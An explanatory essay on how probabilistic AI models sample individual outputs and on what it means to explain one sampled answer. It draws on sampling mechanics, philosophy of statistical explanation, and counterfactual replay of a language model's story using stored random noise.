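# Explaining a single sampled output of a probabilistic AI system

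## How a probabilistic model draws one output

A generative model is a program that learns from many examples and then produces new material of the same kind, such as text, pictures, sound, computer code or molecules. Language models, which chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on, generate text. Most generative models are probabilistic, which means they draw random numbers while producing a result. Two people who send the same request can therefore get different stories, and an automated screening system that rejects an applicant on Monday might have accepted the same CV on Tuesday.

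A *sampled output* is the one result a model produces on a single occasion. Explaining it differs from explaining the model, which means describing how the model turns requests into probabilities, a process that is the same on every occasion. The rejected applicant is asking about one occasion, and what anyone can tell her depends a good deal on where chance enters the process.

### One token at a time

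Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, imagines asking a language model for its favourite colour and getting the reply "Blue". The model first computes a probability for everything that might come next. A separate procedure, the *sampler*, then picks one of the candidates, here "Blue".

Language models work in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. The neural network takes in the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary (often 100,000 or so) a score called a *logit*. The softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the *next-token distribution*. The sampler picks a token from this distribution, the program appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the sampler picks a special end-of-text token or the program reaches a length limit.

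Softmax has one adjustable setting, the *temperature* $T$. A token $i$ with logit $z_i$ gets the probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that only three tokens could answer the question about colours, with logits 2, 1 and 0:

| Token | Logit | Probability at $T=1$ | Probability at $T=0.5$ |
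|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| green | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| red | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

Halving the temperature squares the odds between any two tokens. Blue is 2.7 times as probable as green at temperature 1 and 7.4 times as probable at 0.5. Raising the temperature flattens the distribution. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the token with the highest logit ("greedy decoding"). The same prompt should then always give the same text, although tiny numerical differences between runs can change it.

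Two further settings remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed *p*, and rescales in the same way. In the example at temperature 1, either a *k* of 2 or a *p* of 0.9 removes red, which leaves blue with 73% and green with 27%. The answer is then never red because of a configuration setting, even though the network gave red a 9% chance.

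So the sampling settings are part of the system that produced the output. Beckers even treats one network under two different settings as, in effect, two language models. Users do not always control these settings. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k among the parameters that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores.

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. A hundred tokens that each had a 90% chance make a text with a chance of about 1 in 38,000. The exact wording of almost any long output was therefore improbable, and "this was the likely thing to write" can at best be true of its gist. Each sampled token also becomes an input. Once the sampler has picked "green", the network computes all later probabilities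 from a text that contains "green", just as if the user had typed it. Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, contrasts this with training, where the network receives real text up to each point instead of its own earlier draws.

### Pseudo-random numbers and seeds

One simple way to sample a token is to lay the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, blue covers the stretch from 0 to 0.665, green, with a probability of 24.5%, covers 0.665 to 0.910, and red covers the rest. The software draws a random number between 0 and 1, uniformly, and picks the token whose stretch contains it, so a draw of 0.70 gives green. Other procedures produce the same tokens with the same probabilities, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that the definition of a language model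 doesn't specify which one the software uses.

The random numbers come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that starts from a single number, the *seed*, and computes a long sequence of numbers with no visible pattern. The same seed always yields the same sequence. Beckers therefore concludes that, on a literal reading, a language model on a real computer is deterministic and only looks probabilistic. The random numbers that the sampler used in one run are that run's *sampling noise*. Someone who has the network, the prompt, the settings and the seed can, in principle, replay the run.

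Commercial models have adopted that principle only to a limited extent. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced a seed setting for two of the company's models, together with a code that shows when the company has changed its servers or the model's weights. If seed, settings and code all match, the outputs will "mostly be identical", with no guarantee. The accompanying demonstration is weak evidence for the seed's effect because it changed the temperature as well. Five requests for a news item about a journey to Mars, sent without a seed at temperature 0.7, returned among other things a probe in orbit, a rover on the ground and a crewed SpaceX launch. Five more, sent with the seed 123 at temperature zero, all returned the landing of the Perseverance rover, two of them word for word the same. The average distance between the texts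 (a numerical measure of how far they differ) fell from 0.114 to 0.045. At temperature zero the sampler makes no random draw, so the seed should have had no effect, and most of the improvement presumably came from the temperature.

Microsoft warns in its documentation of the same feature that some variation under identical seeds is "not uncommon" and that longer outputs increase it. The feature may also be discontinued. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum and not an official notice, a customer complains that OpenAI has marked it as deprecated in one interface and left it out of the newer one. Whether or not the feature remains, exact replay is mostly limited to people who run a model on their own machines.

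### Where chance enters in other generators

Language models introduce randomness at the end of each step, after the network's computation. Most image generators instead start from random noise. Tewari compares model families by when randomness enters, and *How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) makes a similar comparison.

| Generator | How it produces a result | Where chance enters |
|---|---|---|
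| Generative adversarial network (GAN) | draw $z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$, compute $x = G(z)$ | once, at the start |
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | draw $z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$, then $x \sim \mathcal{N}(f(z), \sigma^2 I)$ | at the start, with a small second draw around the decoder's output |
| Language model | draw each token from $p(\cdot \mid \text{text so far})$ | at the end of each step |
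| Diffusion model | draw $x_T \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$, then $x_{t-1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu(x_t, t), \sigma_t^2 I)$ down to $x_0$ | at the start, and often again at every denoising step |

Here $\mathcal{N}(0, I)$ stands for a list of independent random numbers from the standard bell curve. A GAN trains its generator $G$ against a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. After training, only the generator runs, and it turns a given $z$ into the same picture every time. A VAE has a decoder $f$ that turns $z$ into a description of possible pictures. Tewari's and Chen's formulas for VAEs both include a second random draw, which adds a little variation around the picture that $f$ has computed, although Tewari counts VAEs among the models where chance enters only once. Diffusion models start with pure noise and clean it up over many steps. Some versions add fresh noise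 along the way. Others follow a deterministic equation, so the starting noise determines the whole picture.

A system can also combine these patterns. Chen describes one that builds its result piece by piece, as a language model does, but generates each piece with a small diffusion process.

A fixed seed makes a generated picture reproducible, which can look much like explaining it. The same software with the same prompt, settings and seed produces the same dog on the same beach, facing left. But nobody can see a dog in the starting noise or find the number that made it face left, because every number in the noise may affect the entire picture. Researchers have found readable features inside some of these networks. *On the Challenges and Opportunities in Generative AI* (Manduchi, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) mentions neurons and layers in GANs and VAEs that correspond to shape, texture or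 pose. Those findings concern what the network does with the noise, and the noise itself still has no readable meaning.

The noise behind a text is a bit easier to explain. The line-from-0-to-1 sampler uses each random number to choose exactly one token, so we can at least say that the 0.70 made the answer "green". The seed and the generator's arithmetic explain why 0.70 came up, but they have nothing to do with colours.

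### Three questions about one output

Say the model's reply was "green", at temperature 1, on a draw of 0.70. Someone who asks "why green?" could mean any of three things:

1. Why did the model assign these probabilities, with 24.5% for green?
2. Why did the sampler draw green on this occasion, rather than blue?
3. What would have come out if something had been different, such as the wording of the question or the temperature?

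The usual methods of interpretability, the field that tries to make neural networks understandable, explain the probabilities. They were designed for fixed functions, which always give the same output for the same input. SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods, score each part of an input by how the function's output changes when parts of the input are changed or removed. Integrated Gradients adds up the function's sensitivity to each part of the input along a path from a blank input to the real one. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reconstruct the computation inside the network. Any of these methods could in principle trace the 24.5% in the colour question back to words in the prompt or to components of the network.

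Manduchi and colleagues argue that SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients scale poorly to current generative models, and that a mechanism found inside a network may be a convenient but incomplete story until somebody validates it. Even a perfect explanation of the next-token distribution would not explain why one run of a prompt ended in "blue" and another in "green". Both runs had exactly the same distribution, so the explanation would be the same for both, and only the random number differed.

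How much this gap matters varies widely from prompt to prompt. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which the language model Qwen3, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, had to give a random number between 1 and 100, all equally likely. It produced only 42. Nearly all the probability must have been on that one answer, so the sampler would pick it almost regardless of the random number it drew, and the probabilities explain the output almost completely. The result also shows that asking for randomness in the prompt is separate from the randomness in the sampler. When three answers each have a substantial probability, or when one random choice early in a long text changes everything after it, the probabilities may leave most of what the person wanted to know unexplained.

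A method that explains the fiftieth token of a text treats the first forty-nine as given, even though chance helped determine them. Its result can be correct about that token without showing how easily the text could have taken a different direction at the third. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of research on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Most of that research examines a single piece of reasoning, although the model defines a distribution over many possible ones. The paper instead uses *resampling*, which means running the model again from a chosen point in its text, with fresh sampling noise, to see how the continuations vary.

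### Intervention and counterfactual

The question of what the model would have produced "if something had been different" is also ambiguous, as the colour example shows. Suppose the temperature had been 0.5 instead of 1.

One way to find out is to set the temperature to 0.5 and ask again repeatedly, with a new random number each time. About 87% of the answers will be blue, 12% green and just under 2% red. This is an *intervention*, which means changing something and generating again with fresh sampling noise. It shows what the altered system tends to do.

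The other way is to reuse the random number from the occasion that produced "green". At temperature 0.5, blue's stretch of the line runs from 0 to 0.867, so the same 0.70 now lands on blue. This is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have come out on that same occasion. Because the random number is known, the answer is "blue" rather than a percentage.

The distinction comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who ranked causal questions on three levels: which things occur together, what happens if one changes something, and what would have happened in a past case had something been different. Ravfogel and colleagues apply it to language models and complain that researchers in the field often call interventions "counterfactuals". Interventions, they write, "only allow us to sample unrelated new observations". A true counterfactual requires separating the network's fixed computation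 from the sampling noise. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) also represents this noise as separate variables. If nobody recorded the noise, one works out which values could have produced the observed text and reuses them in the altered system. The answer then also depends on exactly how the sampler turns noise into tokens.

A fixed function, or a language model at temperature zero, has no sampling noise to keep or replace, so rerunning it on the same input always gives the same answer. That is probably why methods developed for ordinary classifiers never had to choose between keeping the noise and replacing it.

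Beckers doubts that sampled outputs force the choice either. If a model replied "Blue" when asked for its favourite colour, he argues, one can learn what it might have said about its favourite food by asking it about food now. The reply "Blue" carries no information about the food question because it answered a different prompt. On his view, the new runs are the counterfactuals, and anyone with access to the model can produce them. The approach that keeps the noise requires access to and control over the sampler, which rules out the most popular commercial models.

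## A one-word answer: can a chance outcome be explained?

Suppose somebody asks a language model twice for its favourite colour. Both times the network gives "blue" a probability of 0.7 and "purple" 0.1. The sampler returns "blue" on the first run and "purple" on the second. The two runs were identical until the sampling step, so an explanation must either apply equally to both answers or include the random numbers the sampler used.

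Philosophers of science worked on this problem long before language models existed, mostly using the examples of radioactive atoms and patients who may or may not recover. Their positions apply quite directly to the two colours, and differ most on "purple".

### Could anyone have expected the answer?

According to Wesley Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, Carl Hempel proposed the first real theory of statistical explanation in 1962. Hempel improved it in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), and most later writers start from that version.

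For Hempel, an explanation is an argument whose conclusion is that the event happened. The premises include at least one law, and anyone who had known them in advance could have expected the event. Sometimes the premises entail the conclusion. For example, a crystal turned a flame yellow because it was a sodium salt, and all sodium salts turn flames yellow. In statistical cases, the premises only make the conclusion highly probable. For example, John Jones recovered quickly from a streptococcus infection because he took penicillin, and almost all such infections clear up quickly with penicillin.

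"Blue" does moderately well by this standard. Its probability of 0.7 is well below "almost all", but it was still more likely than not. "Purple" has no explanation, because anyone who knew the probabilities would have expected a different answer. Hempel also accepted as inevitable that explanations of this kind can't always be combined. Two "blue" answers in a row have a probability of only 0.49, so one might be able to explain each answer but not the pair.

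Railton (1978) objects to this in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* with the example of a wheel of fortune that has 99 red stops and one black one. Hempel can explain why the wheel stopped on red, but not why it stopped on black. He also can't explain why it stopped at a particular red stop, since each stop has a 1% chance, even though the wheel can't come up red without stopping at one of them. The same problem arises with colour words. If the 0.7 consists of 0.35 for "Blue" with a capital and 0.35 for "blue" without, Hempel might explain why the answer named that colour, but not why it used the spelling it did.

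In *Probable Explanation*, Mellor (1976) accepts most of the criticism of Hempel but still holds that an explanation must make what it explains probable. In his example, the 99.9% chance of getting some tails in ten tosses of a fair coin explains why some tails came up. Similarly, someone who asks the colour question fifty times has a 99.5% chance of seeing "purple" at least once, which explains why it turned up. I think this is right, but it applies to a series of answers and doesn't help a user who asked once and got "purple".

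Hempel also needed a rule about which facts to include. Papineau (1985) shows why with an old patient who takes a drug and recovers. Most people who take the drug recover, which would explain the recovery. But 90% of old people who take it don't, so if the patient had stayed ill, we could have explained that just as well by mentioning his age. The remedy is to include every relevant feature of the situation. Hempel includes every relevant feature we know about, so the correct explanation can change when we learn more. Railton and others dislike this, and it is awkward for the colour question. Whether the 0.7 probability of "blue" explains the answer would depend on whether the operator saved the seed, because a saved seed is one of the known facts and makes the probability one or zero.

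### One explanation for both answers

In *Statistical Explanation vs. Statistical Inference*, Richard Jeffrey (1969) dropped the requirement that an explanation show the outcome was to be expected. He argued that we understand a chance outcome by understanding the process that produced it, and that "the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome". The sampler draws from a distribution with 0.7 on blue and 0.1 on purple, and this time it drew purple. In his view, someone who knows that understands "purple" as well as they would have understood "blue". If they then ask why it was purple, the answer is "By chance".

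Jeffrey let Hempel's kind of argument count as an explanation in "beautiful" cases, where the probability is so close to one that we can act as if it were one. A model that always answers 42 when asked for a random number, as Qwen3 did, would be such a case. Railton points out that if understanding the process is what matters, the size of the probability shouldn't matter even then. Jeffrey could drop the exception and lose little. A more serious worry is that an explanation that fits every possible answer equally well seems not to explain the particular answer the model gave.

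Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, came to a similar view by a different route. He noticed that Hempel's conditions let in explanations that are obviously bad. Suppose a man with a cold takes vitamin C and is well seven days later. Hempel's conditions allow us to explain this by the vitamin, because nearly everyone who takes it recovers that fast. But people recover just as fast without it. In another example, Jones avoided pregnancy because he took his wife's birth control pills, and no man who takes them gets pregnant. What these arguments lack is relevance. A factor $C$ is statistically relevant to a result $B$ in a population $A$ if it changes the probability:

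$$P(B \mid A, C) \neq P(B \mid A)$$

In Salmon's model, a full explanation of a result includes its overall probability in the population, a division of the population by every factor that changes this probability, the probability in each group, and the group the case belongs to. No further factor may change the probability within a group.

To apply this to the colours, suppose that half of the people who ask the question have just been chatting with the model about lavender fields:

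| Conversation | blue | purple | other colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| the question alone | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| the question after a chat about lavender | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| all conversations together | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Our user asked only the question and got "purple". Salmon would explain this by saying that purple has a probability of 0.3 overall, 0.5 when the conversation mentions lavender and 0.1 when it doesn't, and that this conversation didn't. Whether the user wrote "please" belongs in the explanation only if it changes the probabilities. Oddly, this explains "purple" by citing a circumstance that made it less likely. The same statement would also have explained "blue" if that had been the answer.

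Salmon accepted both consequences and knew many people would find them unintuitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* presents the defence that when a process is genuinely indeterministic, nothing further distinguishes the likely outcome from the unlikely one. We know all there is to know in both cases, so we understand both equally well.

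Salmon eventually changed his mind because of a different objection, that statistics don't settle what causes what. A common cause with two effects can produce the same correlations as a causal chain, so he turned to tracing causal processes instead. This ambiguity is much less of a problem with a language model than in medicine, since anyone with access can add or remove the lavender chat and run the question again.

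Railton kept Hempel's deductive argument but changed its conclusion. His own example is a uranium-238 nucleus that emits an alpha particle. The particle has an energy of about 4.2 MeV, and the barrier around the nucleus is 24.2 MeV high, so in classical physics it could never get out. Quantum theory gives it a tiny probability of tunnelling through. A nucleus of this kind lasts 6.5 billion years on average, and the probability that it decays within a short interval $\theta$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda\theta}$, where $\lambda$ is the decay constant. One can deduce this probability, though not the decay. For "purple", the explanation would run as follows:

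1. The weights, the sampling settings and the softmax formula imply that every run of this model on this prompt has a probability of 0.1 of answering "purple".
2. This was such a run.
3. It therefore had a probability of 0.1 of answering "purple".
4. It did answer "purple".

Railton also wants an account of the mechanism behind the first step. A falling barometer lets us predict bad weather but doesn't explain it, and even falling air pressure explains it poorly until we show how pressure changes the weather. For a language model, this means showing how the network gets from a question about colours to a probability of 0.1 for "purple", which is the work of interpretability research.

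One objection is that steps 1 to 3 explain only a probability, and step 4 just repeats what we already knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that quantum mechanics explains only how probable a decay is, never the decay itself. Railton replies that nothing is missing, because the decay was improbable but took place, and the derivation explains how that could happen. He describes the demand for a sufficient reason as well as a demand for "chances without chance".

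He also says what the fourth step is for. To explain the mark that the alpha particle left on a photographic plate, we have to start from the fact that the nucleus decayed, because the tiny probability of decay would not explain the mark. Similarly, if a language model writes "purple" and goes on to write about sunsets, the explanation of the sunsets starts from the fact that it wrote "purple", not from the 10% chance that it would.

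Jeffrey (apart from his exception), Salmon and Railton all treat "blue" and "purple" as equally explicable. Michael Strevens, in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?* (2000), argues that physicists don't work that way, since statistical physics gives probabilistic explanations in which the size of the probability matters. In a standard example, physicists explain why a gas spreads through its container by showing that almost every arrangement of its molecules leads to that outcome.

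On this view, we might say that "blue" has the better explanation. One can object that the gas's behavior has a probability very close to one and involves an enormous number of molecules, while our answer is a single draw with a probability of 0.7. The language-model equivalent of the gas is a long series of runs. In a thousand runs, the share of "blue" has a more than 99.9% chance of falling between 65% and 75%, and the probabilities explain that very well. Strevens could reply to this objection, because he rejects the assumption that all probabilistic explanations have the same form. Single draws and large collections may need different treatment.

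### Blue rather than purple

So far the question has been why the model answered "purple". Users more often want to know why it answered "purple" *rather than "blue"*. David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that these questions have different answers.

Lewis holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history. An answer to a question with "rather than" must give information that would not also have belonged to the causal history of the alternative. For example, Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University invited him. He also liked places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains, but that would have been part of the causal history wherever he went, so it doesn't answer the question.

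Chance events have causal histories too, so we can explain the answer "purple" by citing the user's question, the training data and the network's computation. But "blue" would have had exactly the same history. In Lewis's view, this means nobody can explain why a chance process gave one result rather than another, whatever the probabilities were.

Lewis means this strictly. On his view, if the network also gave "Tuesday" a probability of one in a billion, nobody could explain why the model answered "blue" rather than "Tuesday" either. I find this hard to accept, since the user asked for a colour, and that presumably helps explain why the model didn't answer "Tuesday".

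Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls Lewis's kind of position an "untenable compromise". He argues that if chance events can be explained at all, so can contrasts between them. The odds in the lavender table give one way to spell this out. Without lavender, the odds are 7 to 1 for blue over purple. After a chat about lavender, they are 5 to 3 for purple over blue. When the model answers "purple" after such a chat, the lavender helps explain why it didn't answer "blue". The user's request for a colour doesn't help explain that, because it makes both answers more likely, but it does help explain why the model didn't answer "Tuesday".

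Lewis counted causes that merely make an effect more probable, so the lavender can help answer "why purple?" even though it didn't guarantee "purple". A defender of Lewis could object that it doesn't explain "why purple rather than blue?", because blue still had a probability of 0.3 and nothing made the sampler avoid it. But it seems inconsistent to require a guarantee only when the question includes "rather than". Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, criticizes Lewis from the opposite side, arguing that even a chance event with a proper explanation still happens, in a sense, for no reason.

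Elliott Sober takes a position in between. He argues that a probabilistic theory can explain why one thing happened rather than another only if it gives what happened the higher probability. Our user asked the question alone, which made "blue" more likely than "purple", so the probabilities might explain why a run gave "blue" rather than "purple", but never the reverse. The odds approach is more permissive. If the British spelling "colour" doubled the odds of purple against blue, from 1:14 to 1:7, the spelling would be part of the reason the answer was "purple" rather than "blue", even though blue remained far more likely. In 2018, Elzein, who writes about free will, still called it a significant controversy whether contrastive explanation requires determinism.

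### Deriving the answer from the seed

If the sampler uses a pseudo-random number generator, as it normally does, the answer can also be explained another way, because the weights, code, prompt, settings and seed together entail it. Suppose the sampler answers "blue" when the generator gives a number between 0 and 0.7, and "purple" when the number is between 0.7 and 0.8. If the seed gave 0.31 on the first run and a different seed gave 0.75 on the second, the answers had to be "blue" and "purple".

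Several of the philosophers above have reason to accept this as an explanation. It has the form of Hempel's deductive argument, and anyone who did the arithmetic beforehand could have expected the answer with certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that biology and economics have many narrow generalisations that seem to explain things without clearly being laws. A computer program behaves more regularly than most of them, so it may explain the answer even if it isn't a law of nature. The derivation also answers Lewis's contrastive question, because the causal history of one run contained 0.31 and that of the other contained 0.75. Sober, too, holds that a true deterministic theory explains every true contrast, including the improbable ones.

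Railton goes further and says that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance." In his example, 99% of patients with glandular fever get swollen glands. If some hidden condition determines in advance who will get them, the 99% only summarizes what happens, and no statistical explanation is possible. A seed is that kind of hidden condition. Beckers offers a literal reading on which a seeded language model is deterministic. On that reading, no run ever had a 10% chance of "purple", so the first step of the four-step explanation would be false and only the derivation from the seed would be left. Salmon's model leads to the same conclusion, since the seed changes the probability within every group in the table.

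Emery (2012) offers one way to resist this. In *Chance, Indeterminacy, and Explanation*, she argues against the view that chances exist only where the fundamental laws are indeterministic. If she is right, 0.1 may be a real chance even though a program computed the draw. Without a view like hers, Railton's restriction would make the explanation of "purple" depend on whether the engineers used a pseudo-random generator or a radioactive source for the sampler, even if the answers looked exactly the same.

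The main reason for doubting the seed derivation applies even if the derivation is correct. Apart from the probabilities, which were the same in both runs, it contains nothing that would favour one colour over another. Whether 0.75 gives "purple" depends on the order in which the software lays the words along the line. If purple comes first (0 to 0.1), the other colours next (0.1 to 0.3) and blue last (0.3 to 1), the same seed gives "blue", even though the network and all its probabilities are unchanged. So the word "purple" resulted from the order of a list and a piece of arithmetic, neither of which has anything to do with what the word means.

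The seed is relevant because a different one could have changed the answer, whereas Jones would have avoided pregnancy even without the birth control pills. At temperature zero, however, the seed is as irrelevant as the pills. We can validly deduce "blue" from the premises that every run of this prompt with seed 123 gives "blue" and that this run used seed 123, but every other seed would have given "blue" as well.

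Entailment alone is also not enough for an explanation. From the answer "purple" we can deduce that the random number lay between 0.7 and 0.8, but the answer doesn't explain the number. The encyclopedia's standard example is a flagpole and its shadow. We can calculate the length of either from the other, but only the flagpole explains the shadow. The seed derivation runs in the right direction, from cause to effect.

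What is wrong with it, for most people who would ask, is closer to something Lewis says about deductive arguments in general. They can give us a lot of information about the part of the causal history we were willing to take for granted, and nothing new about the part we care about. A developer who is trying to reproduce a bug wants the seed. Somebody who wonders why the model likes purple wants to know about the training data, the prompt and the network, and in their case the honest answer is that the model favours blue and they got an unlikely draw. (If they ask the model itself, it may well mention lavender or royalty, but the random number was never part of the network's input.)

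Lewis would count even that answer as an explanation. In one of his examples, a CIA man happened to be present when "His Excellency" dropped dead. When we hear that this was a coincidence, we learn that there was no plot. Likewise, a user who hears that "purple" was an unlikely draw learns that nobody had tuned the model to prefer purple and that nothing they typed had steered it there. We can say this only if we know the probabilities, because the seed derivation would look the same for a model that gave "purple" a probability of 0.99.

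## A story replayed with the same random numbers

A random number explains very little about a word, as the seed behind "purple" showed, but holding it fixed while changing something else can be useful. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues did this with a short story. They asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, for a fantasy story about a captain, with either a happy or a sad ending. It wrote about Captain Lyra, who sails the "Maelstrom's Fury" in search of the Golden Isle, said to grant one wish to whoever finds it. She finds the island and reaches for a chest of gold, but the island fades away, and she realises that she has lost the love of her crew and her family for nothing.

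How would this story have continued if the captain's name had been Maeve?

### Why running the model again doesn't answer this

The obvious method is to change the name in the first sentence, give the model the edited sentence as the start of its answer, and let it write the rest. When Chatzi and colleagues did this, the story diverged from the original within a few words. In the new version, Maeve's island belongs to a sea goddess who grants eternal youth. The goddess vanishes and leaves a box, from which Maeve learns that the price of eternal youth was never to find it.

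The sampler also drew new random numbers, so the new name may have had nothing to do with the goddess. With new numbers, the unedited sentence about Lyra would probably have led to a different story too. This method is an intervention, so it shows only what kind of story the model tends to write about a Captain Maeve.

Reusing the seed looks like the remedy, but it fails for a bookkeeping reason. Suppose the opening sentence has 25 tokens. In the original run, the sampler used the generator's first 25 batches of random numbers to write that sentence, and the 26th batch for the first token of the second sentence. In the rerun, the opening sentence is part of the input, so the sampler needs no random numbers for it and starts the second sentence with the first batch. The sequence of numbers is the same, but each number now goes to a different place in the story. (If the edit were in the user's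 request instead, the sampler would start from the first batch both times, and the same seed should work.)

### Separating the network from the draw

What is missing is a way to continue from the middle of the story with the numbers that belong there. Chatzi and colleagues get this from a *structural causal model*, in which every variable is a fixed function of its causes and a separate noise term. For step $i$ of a text, the model has three equations:

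$$D_i = f_D(S_{i-1}), \qquad T_i = f_T(D_i, U_i), \qquad S_i = S_{i-1} \circ T_i$$

These are the usual steps of generation. Here $f_D$ is the network, $f_T$ is the sampler, $S_{i-1}$ is the text so far (including the prompt), $D_i$ is the next-token distribution, $T_i$ is the new token, and $\circ$ means appending it. The noise $U_i$ is the only source of randomness, so the prompt and the noise together determine the whole text.

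To ask about Maeve, one replaces $S_i$, the text up to the end of the first sentence, with the edited version. Generation then continues from step $i+1$ with the original noise $U_{i+1}$, $U_{i+2}$ and so on. The noise is indexed by the steps of the original run, so the edited sentence can be longer or shorter than the original.

Other samplers would give other counterfactuals, and Beckers thinks that mainly practical concerns motivate the usual choice, which is *Gumbel-max sampling*:

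$$T_i = \arg\max_{t} \left\{ \log D_{i,t} + U_{i,t} \right\}$$

Every token $t$ in the vocabulary gets its own random number $U_{i,t}$ from the Gumbel distribution. The sampler adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum. Software can generate a Gumbel number by drawing a uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computing $-\ln(-\ln u)$. Ninety percent of Gumbel numbers lie between about −1.1 and 3.0.

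It isn't obvious that this gives each token the right probability, but the proof is short. For a token with probability $p$, the chance that its sum stays below some value $x$ is $\exp(-p\,e^{-x})$. The chance that all tokens other than $m$ stay below $x$ is the product of such terms, which is $\exp(-(1-p_m)\,e^{-x})$. To get the chance that $m$ wins, we add up over every value $x$ that its sum could take:

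$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \int p_m e^{-x}\, e^{-p_m e^{-x}}\, e^{-(1-p_m)e^{-x}}\, dx = p_m \int e^{-x} e^{-e^{-x}}\, dx = p_m$$

The last integral equals one because it is the total area under the Gumbel density. Ravfogel and colleagues also point to a result from choice theory. If a sampler adds independent noise from the same distribution to each logit and picks the option with the largest sum, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities when there are more than two options.

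Suppose there are only two tokens, A and B, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and noise values 0.2 and 0.5. The sampler draws A. The table shows this draw and what the same noise gives if an edit changes the probabilities.

| Probabilities of A and B | Sum for A | Sum for B | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 (original) | −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 | −0.92 + 0.5 = −0.42 | A |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | −0.36 + 0.2 = −0.16 | −1.20 + 0.5 = −0.70 | A |
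| 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.69 + 0.2 = −0.49 | −0.69 + 0.5 = −0.19 | B |

B has 0.3 more noise than A, so A is sampled as long as it is more than $e^{0.3} \approx 1.35$ times as probable as B. A is therefore still sampled after any edit that leaves its probability above about 57%.

In the second row, A would have stayed whatever the noise had been. If the sampler drew A, then A's sum was larger than B's. The edit multiplies A's probability by 1.17 and B's by 0.75, which raises A's sum and lowers B's, so A must still be ahead. This property is called *counterfactual stability*. If the sampler originally drew A, an edit can't replace it with B when

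$$\frac{p'_A}{p_A} \geq \frac{p'_B}{p_B}$$

where $p$ stands for the probabilities before the edit and $p'$ for those after it. With more than two tokens, the original token can lose even though it has become more probable. If an edit raises "blue" from 0.5 to 0.55 and "purple" from 0.1 to 0.4, the replay may turn "blue" into "purple".

Oberst and Sontag introduced the condition in 2019, for decision problems, to rule out counterfactuals that seem unnatural. Haugh and Singal have since found cases where it allows some counterfactuals it was meant to exclude, and they argue that anyone using it should justify doing so in each application. The guarantee also fails under top-k and top-p sampling, because an edit can push the original token out of the set eligible for sampling.

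The remaining problem is storing the noise. A story of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 100,000 involves 20 million Gumbel numbers. Chatzi and colleagues instead store the state of the random number generator before each token, which takes 16 integers per token in PyTorch, a widely used software library. The generator can recreate all the noise from the story's 3,200 integers, given the same weights, settings and software.

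### What became of Captain Maeve

The replayed story has the same ship, seven seas and island that grants a wish, word for word up to "After a lifetime of searching". Then a happy ending replaces Lyra's sad one. Maeve spots the island's shimmering shores, steps into a radiant light and wishes for her lost love, a sailor named Eamon. He comes out of the mist, and they kiss as the sun goes down.

The two texts diverge where the original repeats the name "Lyra". With the captain now called Maeve, "Lyra" is no longer a plausible next word, and the replay continues with "she" rather than "Maeve". From then on, the network computes its probabilities from a slightly different text. The replay soon mentions the shimmering shores instead of "the island on the horizon", and the differences grow.

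Since the noise was the same, the edit to the name did cause the happy ending on this occasion. It would be wrong to conclude that the model associates the name Maeve with happy endings. Chatzi and colleagues made three other small edits to Lyra's story:

- When they renamed the ship the "Cyclone's Rage", a rival captain turned up and defeated Lyra.
- When the ship's captain gazed out at the endless "blue" instead of the endless "sea", Lyra got her lost love back.
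- When they deleted the word "trusty", the story stayed the same until its last few words, which leave the captain lost at sea instead of haunted by what might have been.

Two of the four edits produced a happy ending, and one of those two didn't change the name. The ending seems to have been close to going either way, so almost any edit might have changed it. Finding out whether Maeve does better than Lyra in general would require generating many stories about each, and these wouldn't need to reuse the same random numbers.

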